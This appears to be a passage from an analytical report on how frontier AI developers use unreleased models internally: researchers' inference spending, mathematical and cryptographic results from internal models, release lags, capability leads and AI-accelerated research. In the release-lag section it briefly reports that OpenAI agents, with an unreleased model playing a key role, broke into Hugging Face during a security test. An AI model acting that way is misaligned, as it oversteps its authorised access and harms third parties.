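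A customer who runs one agent could run five tomorrow, so only cost and access add to the internal lead.

### What list prices hide

The Rundown AI notes that list prices are not a measure of what OpenAI itself pays to run the same work. That cost depends on where the chips come from.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of the list price is margin and the other 40% covers chips, electricity and data centres. The October median of $2,400 would then cost OpenAI one of the following amounts:

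| Chips used for the work | Cost of $2,400 of use at list prices |
|---|---|
| Chips that would have stood idle | little more than the electricity |
| Extra chips that the developer rents for the purpose | $960 |
| Chips that would have served customers at list price | $2,400 in lost sales |

In the last case, the developer effectively pays the same price as its customers, but it may still choose research over sales because it expects to earn more from a better model. OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents highly. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

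When extra chips are available, a developer gets more inference than its customers for the same money because it doesn't pay its own margin. With a margin of m, it can buy 1/(1 − m) times as many tokens as a customer who pays list price, which is 2.5 times as many at a 60% margin and five times as many at 80%. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's average estimate, a customer with the same budget could afford the same performance about four months later at a 60% margin and about seven and a half months later at 80%. The real advantage may be smaller, because large customers can negotiate discounts and flat monthly plans can cost heavy users less than the list price per token.

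So the price difference alone is probably modest. If customers' prices included a 60% margin, a developer that used 50 times as many tokens per researcher as a customer did would still spend 20 times as much money, so most of the difference in usage would come from its decision to spend more.

### Inference that the figures leave out

OpenAI's dollar figures cover coding agents that its researchers use, but developers also run models without an employee using them directly. Reinforcement learning is probably the largest such use. Every practice attempt the model makes is inference, though developers usually count the whole process as training. In its September report, OpenAI tracked this work separately, by the number of chips allocated to it.

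Developers also run models to test them, to generate training data for other models and to monitor agents. Some of this work runs automatically in large batches. The running times in the Codex study exclude jobs started by batch scripts, so an employee could use a script to launch thousands of attempts at one problem without adding to the total.

This matters most for the budget of a single experiment. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 preview used an estimated $456,000 of inference on 100 puzzles at its larger budget. The median researcher would take 190 days to use that much at the October 2026 rate, and far longer at the August rate. Figures for coding agents might omit such a run.

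### How developers divide their compute

The dollar figures cover only OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind may use agents quite differently. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September report unusually detailed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures that Anthropic hopes will let the public follow AI development: how much of the research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how a developer allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these measures. The share of research performed by AI isn't an amount of inference, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's dollars per day.

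Secrecy limits what even a well-informed outsider can publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on non-public information that Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

A breakdown of a developer's compute would show how much it could still move from customers to its own work. The breakdown would need at least three parts, for training, inference by staff, and serving customers, because a split between research and customers would combine the first two.

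Suppose, for example, that a company has 1,000 researchers who use agents as heavily as OpenAI's did in October, and that it sells $25 billion of inference a year at list prices. At the lower bound of $3,260 per researcher per day, staff use comes to about $0.8 billion over 250 working days, or 3% of all the inference the company runs for staff and customers. At the lognormal average of $11,400, it comes to about $2.9 billion, or 10%.

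That leaves the company a lot of room to increase its own use, but staff use would match customer use in three to five months if it kept doubling monthly and sales stayed level. The company would then have to buy many more chips, take them from training or turn customers away. Moving compute within research is easier, as OpenAI found in August when restrictions on one model led researchers to use others. If the company moved compute away from paying customers, outsiders might first notice slower service or tighter usage limits.

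## What have unreleased systems done that public ones had not?

In 2026, models unavailable to ordinary customers settled a series of famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, and found weaknesses in cryptography. Open problems are a demanding test because there is no solution to copy. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but not which model found the argument, what the search cost or how much people helped. Outsiders depend on the developer for that information.

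### Proofs from a single prompt

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n and is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

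The system was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special software for searching through proofs. It solved the problem while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's questions. Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof, and Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved the result within weeks. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute.

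In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results from an internal version of its next model, Astra, including new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high-dimensional space. The model produced the mathematical arguments, and people prepared the manuscripts with its help. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The wording suggests that this figure is the total for all ten, but Willison (2026) reads it as the price of each, so the cost per problem was somewhere between $200 and $2,000. Customers could use a version of Astra by 8 September, when Friar (2026) presented GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's current model in *The Work Now Within Reach*.

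The largest release came on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the compute for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription anyone can buy.

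The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every variable needs a colour, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. It holds that no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can (unless P = NP, which most experts doubt). Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof also rules out efficient methods for even slightly improving on the standard approximations to many optimisation problems, again unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

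### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month earlier, OpenAI had used a far larger budget on a single question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though the fluid's total energy stays finite.

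OpenAI's researchers began the effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The model they used had been in training only since 28 August, and OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Groups of agents tried every open Millennium problem and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle one of the easier questions, on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).

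OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, the staff switched to a further-trained version of the model. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and passed them to the other groups. A group of around 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

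The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems combined. The Navier–Stokes output alone would cost $5.2 million at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million tokens. That fits TechSpot's report that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing. The median OpenAI researcher would need almost nine working years to use $5.2 million of inference at October's rate of $2,400 a day.

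The human contribution is disputed. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had already solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on the version of Navier–Stokes with a force only after learning of their work. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort, but says that it gave its agents all the official versions of the problem and that neither they nor its researchers saw the pair's work before publication. If Buckmaster is right, some of the credit belongs to a hint about where to look, which token counts don't include.

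### 3-SAT and exotic spheres

On 16 October, an internal Claude model found the core of a new method for 3-SAT with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for n variables, where c is some constant above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with the new method, whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

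OpenAI released its own refutation, with a Lean proof, ten days later. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Two companies had unreleased models capable of the same discovery in the same month, which suggests that a company's internal models can be well ahead of what its customers can use but barely ahead of a competitor's.

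In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, to which an unnamed internal model had found a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched one to one in a way that is continuous in both directions. They have the same smooth structure only if some such match also has no sharp corners or infinite slopes in either direction.

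GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof shows that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many. GeekRadar gives no running time or cost, and the result is too recent for a meaningful comparison with released models.

### Cryptography, with and without a price

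On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether a released model could have found the same weaknesses.

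An earlier attack was on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, which had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, which was not yet in use, the day after the paper was published.

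The researcher gave the model some guidance. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work reminding the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Such guidance takes little effort. At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher would use $100,000 of inference in about 42 days. Many companies and governments could have paid $100,000, but in July only a restricted group had access to Mythos Preview.

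### Model, budget or setup?

All these results came from models that ordinary customers could not buy at the time. The budgets and setups varied much more, as the better-documented cases show:

| Result | Inference budget | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Success rate measured later at several budgets | One general-purpose model, no special search software |
| HAWK (July) | About $100,000 over 60 hours | One researcher working with the model |
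| Ten results (August) | $200 to $2,000 each | Model produced the arguments, people helped write them up |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | About 130 billion output tokens | Around 10,000 agents, with staff redirecting them |
| October collection | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average result | Mostly one agent and one prompt |

The October collection is the best evidence that the model itself matters. Ordinary subscribers could match the average budget and type a single prompt, so most of the lead probably came from the model. Navier–Stokes is the hardest case to interpret because the model, the budget and the setup were all unusual.

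Neither announcement includes a run of a released model on the same problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, makes the same complaint about the August results. He thinks OpenAI should have given GPT-5.6 Sol the ten problems with a similar budget, and suspects that it didn't because the comparison would have been worse marketing. Four disclosures would largely separate the ingredients:

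- how often a released model succeeds with the same budget and setup
- how often the unreleased model succeeds with a budget that ordinary customers use
- how often the unreleased model succeeds with the same number of tokens but a plain setup
- the prompts, and a record of when people stepped in

For Navier–Stokes, the first of these would mean giving GPT-6 Astra the same system of 10,000 agents for 88 hours, perhaps several times, because one failure could be bad luck. That would cost millions of dollars. Testing on the Euler problem would be much cheaper, since running about 100 agents for 50 hours takes about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. A developer would have to run such tests before announcing the result, since later models may have been trained on the proof.

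*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, comes closest to a properly controlled comparison. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, in the same setup and without human help. Each attempt was limited to $300 of inference and 72 hours of working time, and it counted only if it produced a Lean proof or disproof of the conjecture.

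GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A score of two against zero could easily be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra again on the same problems. Counting those runs, it solved the two conjectures in all ten of its attempts, and none of the ten cost more than $271. The other four models made eight attempts at them and failed every time. On these two problems, then, a better model did what $300 of inference could not do for the older ones. (The models had equal dollars rather than equal tokens, so a cheaper model could write more.)

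A larger budget helped too. With repeated attempts, some of them at higher spending limits, Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. One of the three extra solutions cost $363 and another $617, so a customer could have afforded either if they had known which problem to choose. But 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions, so progress on most of the list probably depends on a better model or setup.

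### The problems that stayed unsolved

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because developers seldom reveal how many problems they tried. The August results are an example. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but said it had not spent much on each one and could push inference compute much further. If, for example, OpenAI spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems and solved ten, each solution would have cost $20,000 once the failed attempts were included.

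One genuine solution to a famous problem proves that the system could solve it, however many failures went unreported. But without a count of those failures, the solution doesn't show how likely the system is to solve the next problem, which anyone predicting the pace of research needs to know.

OpenAI disclosed more in October. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made substantial progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried. If failures used as much compute as successes, then counting the failures, each success took the equivalent of 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro rather than three. The true figure may be higher, since a model that finds no proof has less reason to stop early. At three hours per problem, a subscriber working through all 4,000 one at a time would need 500 days. So even where the compute per problem was ordinary, trying 4,000 problems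 took resources that few customers would commit.

A model's success rate is simpler to measure honestly when outsiders choose the problems, because the developer cannot quietly leave out the ones its model failed. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that experts had built from questions in their own research.

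Some announced successes also turn out to be wrong. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others that day and made more corrections later in the month. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 papers, but one day is too short to check hundreds of papers. Early counts of successes are therefore provisional, except for results with Lean proofs.

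Selection can also hide a developer's successes. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's model kept producing proofs in private while mathematicians were still arguing about Navier–Stokes. An outsider who counted announcements in late September would have missed hundreds of results. An advisory group of mathematicians asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but OpenAI declined, so more unannounced results will probably accumulate.

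### What released models could already do

Public models have also produced famous results. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about functions that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or squeezes volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can move every point back to where it started. The reported function, in three dimensions, has such a determinant but sends several points to the same place, so no function can reverse it.

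Alpöge presented the Jacobian counterexample on 19 July and, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, credited Claude Fable 5, which outsiders could also use. In early August, users reported that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, in their ordinary chat interfaces, had both proved one of OpenAI's ten August results, the existence of non-sofic groups. The Jacobian counterexample is therefore good evidence that public capability was already high. It is slightly weaker evidence of what a typical customer could do, because Alpöge works for Anthropic and may not have had a customer's budget or usage limits.

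Alpöge also tested Fable on the August problems. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge had solutions to five of the ten within a day. Alpöge says Fable worked autonomously from a generic prompt with no internet access. He mentions a similar setup for the unit distance problem, so a Claude model has apparently repeated that result too. The writer Gary Marcus took the five solutions as proof that OpenAI had misled people by announcing its results without a control group.

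Mowshowitz concludes instead that Fable and Sol were better than people had realised. Once people know that a problem is within reach of current models, they try it harder and in the right way. On this view, OpenAI was ahead in August partly because it was willing to try a long list of hard problems, which a customer with a few thousand dollars could also have done. But at least one outsider had already tried one of the ten problems, quantum parallel repetition. Henry Yuen, who had proved an earlier theorem on it, had used GPT-5.5 a month before and made little progress. Fable solved it, so for this problem the choice between two released models may have mattered more than access to an unreleased one.

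Fable's five out of ten probably still understates the gap. OpenAI's list contained only problems that one model had already solved, and these are the ones a slightly weaker model is most likely to solve too. On the 68 conjectures that Bloom chose in advance, Fable 5 solved none at $300 each. Released models could also be tested on the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress in October. If they solved a good number of those, the internal lead in mathematics would be smaller than the 372 successes suggest.

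## How long do models stay internal before release?

Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic gave that date in the model's system card, the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. Developers seldom say when internal use began, so outsiders usually have to infer it from other evidence, such as an outside test or a result from an unreleased model.

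### Release lags since GPT-4

In the table below, only Mythos Preview has a published start date. "By" means that the model was already running on that date, so staff may have used it much earlier and the true lag may be longer. Most of the launch dates come from Epoch AI. Many of the testing dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects statements from system cards and evaluators. (Its author had a Claude model do the research and spot-checked the results.)

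| Model | First internal use | Outside testing | Restricted access | General release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | by August 2022 | recruitment of testers from August 2022 | | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 | by December 2024 | December 2024 | | 16 April 2025 | about 4 months, but the released model differed |
| GPT-5 | by 10 July 2025 | from 10 July | | 7 August 2025 | at least 4 weeks |
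| OpenAI's olympiad model | by July 2025 | | | not by early August 2025 | months, as planned |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by 24 January 2026 | from 24 January | | 5 February 2026 | at least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | March | 7 April | none; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | 6 weeks to restricted access, 15 weeks to Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | by 2 April 2026 | from 2 April | | 23 April 2026 | at least 3 weeks |
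| GPT-5.6 Sol | by 26 June 2026 | report on 26 June | | 9 July 2026 | at least 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | by early August 2026 | August | 3 September | by 8 September 2026 | at least a month |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | before 9 November 2026 | | Mythos 5.2, for approved organisations | 9 November 2026 | unknown |

The olympiad model's internal period has no firm end date, but Acharya and Delaney expected it to last months. After GPT-5, the next OpenAI models to raise the top score on Epoch AI's index were GPT-5 Pro on 7 October and GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. If either inherited the olympiad model's abilities, which is a guess, the lag was about two and a half months for GPT-5 Pro or five months for GPT-5.2 Pro.

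The earliest dated evidence for Astra is OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which describes internal tests "over the past few days" before 7 August. Some version of Astra must be older, because OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test in July. Internal use starting in late July or early August would also fit Willison's guess about why researchers' spending on agents jumped that summer.

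OpenAI had a better model before it had finished releasing Astra. On 28 August it restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. This run probably produced the Navier–Stokes model, whose training began the same day. Researchers started using that model on 1 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first outside organisations got Astra on 3 September. Astra's release therefore reduced OpenAI's lead over publicly available models but did not end it. If the newer model became GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, it stayed internal for between two and three months.

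It is harder to tell how long the newest Claude models stayed internal. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers with large software migrations before release, but doesn't say when this began. If the internal Claude model that found the 3-SAT method on 16 October was the one that Anthropic released on 9 November, it was internal for at least 24 days.

Some models are never released. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Any average of release lags excludes such models and those not yet released, so it underestimates how long developers have models to themselves.

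### Why developers wait

Developers most often give safety testing as the reason for keeping a model internal. After the August tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and slowed development until it had the right safeguards.

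Some of these precautions restrict the developer as well as its customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a version of Astra had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely. Because checks like these delay the start of internal use, they don't lengthen the release lag and can shrink the internal lead.

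Fear of misuse restricts outsiders' access to a model but not the developer's own use of it. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, about 150 of them according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this restriction. The company wanted defenders to have the model first, and it needed time to build safeguards for a public version.

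Those safeguards also make "general release" less clear-cut than the table suggests. Anthropic split the next model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026), and later did the same with version 5.2. A customer who wants help with hacking or biology may therefore still be waiting for abilities that the same model has had internally for months.

Cost probably contributed to the delay too, although Anthropic gives security as its reason. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost about half as much as Mythos Preview and twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview therefore cost about four times as much as Opus 4.8, and few customers would have paid that for everyday work. A developer can use such a model for its own hardest problems while training a cheaper one to sell.

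Releasing a model also helps competitors, who can train their own models on its answers (distillation). Nobody outside the company can do this with a model that stays internal. Fable 5 refuses prompts related to distillation and gives worse answers about how to build cutting-edge AI.

Governments can also cause delays. Forkast reports that Britain's AI Security Institute and other agencies were to test Astra. A US government order had taken Fable 5 offline when Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

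### Why they hurry

An unreleased model earns nothing directly, and the amount it could earn falls quickly. If prices follow Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold yearly fall in costs, each month of waiting cuts what customers will pay for the same performance by about a fifth. The developer still benefits from using the model in its own research, but it needs other money to pay for the chips.

Competition gives developers another reason not to wait. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that the company presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models while trying to regain the initiative.

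This hurry leaves outside evaluators little time. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first version of the model 12 days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

### Are the lags growing?

Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence for Acharya and Delaney's view that developers increasingly hold back their best systems. Anthropic considered the model a large advance but decided not to sell it, and the public got something comparable only 15 weeks after the model's first internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, treats weeks or months of internal use as normal for frontier companies. As models become better at hacking or biology, developers will have more reasons to restrict them.

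The best evidence on the other side is the public's long wait for GPT-4. OpenAI was recruiting outside testers for it in August 2022, seven months before launch. Outsiders were testing GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, GPT-5 four weeks before launch, and GPT-5.5 three weeks before. These intervals may partly reflect when developers chose to invite testers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could have been in internal use for months before Apollo saw it.

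OpenAI's release schedule is stronger evidence against a long lag. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it released a new flagship every seven to twelve weeks. A model held for six months would have reached customers after two or three of its successors. Developers can work on several models at once, so frequent releases are compatible with a lag of two or three months, but a routine six-month lag looks unlikely.

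The lag for ordinary flagship models has probably fallen since GPT-4, or at least not grown. Lags do seem to have varied more since 2025. Most models still come out within weeks of the first outside test, but a few of the most capable ones wait for months or are never released. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) refers to incidents that OpenAI found during internal use, so even this model, which had a short visible lag, was in use inside the company before 26 June. Settling how long models stay internal would require developers to publish the dates when internal use began.

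### The same lag at a faster pace

The length of the lag doesn't determine the size of the lead. If models improve steadily and the public always gets them after the same delay, then

lead = release lag × pace of improvement.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Before that, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

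| Pace | Lead from a 2-month lag | Lead from a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 1 point | 3 points |
| 14 points a year | 2.3 points | 7 points |
| 28 points a year | 4.7 points | 14 points |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 2.2 points more than GPT-5.4, which scored 6.5 points more than GPT-5. At the current pace, a two-month lead is therefore about the size of one ordinary model update, and a six-month lead is the size of several. A two-month lead would be hard to detect even with full access, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for a top model is about plus or minus three points.

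GPT-4 stayed internal for seven months, which at the old pace of progress gave OpenAI a 3.5-point lead over public models by early 2023. At 14 points a year, a developer would get the same lead by keeping a model internal for three months.

The lead can also grow while public scores keep rising at their usual rate. Suppose the lag is always six months and a developer's internal pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on 1 January. By 1 July its lead has grown from 7 points to 14, but public scores have still risen at 14 points a year because the models released so far date from before the change.

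### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Progress comes in steps, so just after a new model arrives, the lead can be much larger than the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. Mythos Preview is a good test because Anthropic published the date internal use began and a chart of the model's score on the company's own version of the ECI. That version uses Epoch AI's statistical method, but most of its benchmarks are internal to Anthropic.

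Anthropic fitted one straight line to the progress of its earlier models and another to that of its most recent ones. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on a forecasting blog, uses the steepest estimate, 4.28, to calculate that the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought as much progress as 8.6 months at the earlier pace.

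The same analysis also gives a lower estimate, based on scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview read off the chart. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months. The steepest line implies a gain of 11 points in two months, which is more than the chart seems to show. One possible reason is that Opus 4.6 scored above the first line, so the second line started below the model's real score. Six months is the better estimate, and subtracting the two months that actually passed puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend.

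Even that figure depends on one model. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars, and Anthropic acknowledges that a different choice of benchmarks could have changed it. Anthropic may also train its models more heavily for the skills its internal benchmarks measure. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. The jump may therefore have come from a larger, more expensive type of model rather than from faster improvement across all of Anthropic's models.

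*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, also found that Anthropic had set the scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic corrected the error in its next system card. The error matters little here, because stretching a scale changes the number of points but not the ratio between two slopes.

The consultant also used the scores to predict Mythos Preview's METR time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by the model with a given reliability. The prediction at 80% reliability was 5.5 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for the early version it tested in March, compared with 1 hour and 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is a large improvement, but smaller than the consultant predicted from Anthropic's index, unless the final version was much better.

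Anthropic's progress also has to be compared with everyone else's, since customers can buy from its rivals. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, about two points below the industry trend, so part of the jump was Anthropic catching up. The corrected chart puts Mythos Preview about 7 points above Opus 4.6. Adding those to Epoch AI's score for Opus 4.6 gives roughly 162:

| Date in 2026 | Best public model | ECI | Lead of Mythos Preview, at 162 |
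|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5.8 points |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 3.4 points |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.3 points |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | none |

These leads are very rough estimates, because a point on Anthropic's scale may not equal a point on Epoch AI's, and the version that staff had in February may have been weaker than the one in April. But the pattern is plausible. The lead initially equaled about five months of ordinary progress, and it nearly disappeared within two months because OpenAI released better models, not because Anthropic released this one. Over those 58 days, the lead averaged 3.8 points, while multiplying the lag by the pace of progress would give 2.2.

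The lead may have been larger in hacking, the field that worried Anthropic most. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can build working attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* disputes that the jump was so large. On a Microsoft cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly on the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 tied with it in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. If the tie is right, customers could buy a model as good at those tasks 58 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview.

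## Does internal use speed up AI research and widen the lead?

A developer can widen its internal lead by using it for AI research. Agents can take over research work, so the next model is ready sooner. A developer can also use a lot of inference compute to produce good answers, then train the next model on them so that it gives similar answers with less compute. Published evidence is much better on agents doing research than on training models with these answers.

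### Agents that help build their successors

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code, test it in small training runs, analyse the results and add whatever worked to the next large run. Agents can now do some of the work at most of these steps. If they shorten the cycle, the next model arrives sooner and is a better agent for the following cycle.

Using AI to speed up research doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it was with the previous one. If each successor takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, development times shrink from 6 months to 5.2 and then 4.5, but if each takes 1.6 times as much, they grow to 6.4 and then 6.8.

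Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems design and build their own successors without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not yet reached that point. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

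### Expensive answers as training data

Ord describes how a developer can turn a large inference budget into a better model:

1. Give the current model far more inference compute than usual, so that it produces better answers than it normally could (amplification).
2. Train a model to produce answers of that quality directly, at ordinary cost (distillation).
3. Give the improved model a large budget too, and repeat.

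His precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure looked many moves ahead to choose among them. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, which made the next search stronger. Repeating this took the program from random play to a level above any human player.

In the earlier language model example, 100 attempts and a perfect checker turn a 2% success rate into 87%. If training on the resulting solutions raises the model's single-attempt success rate on new problems to 20%, one attempt succeeds as often as eleven did before. The next round also needs less compute, since ten attempts are enough to solve 89% of the problems.

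The developer pays for this search only once. At $1 per attempt, 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems cost $10 million. If customers later use the model a billion times, that comes to one cent per use. A developer can therefore justify an inference budget that would make no sense for a customer who wants a single answer.

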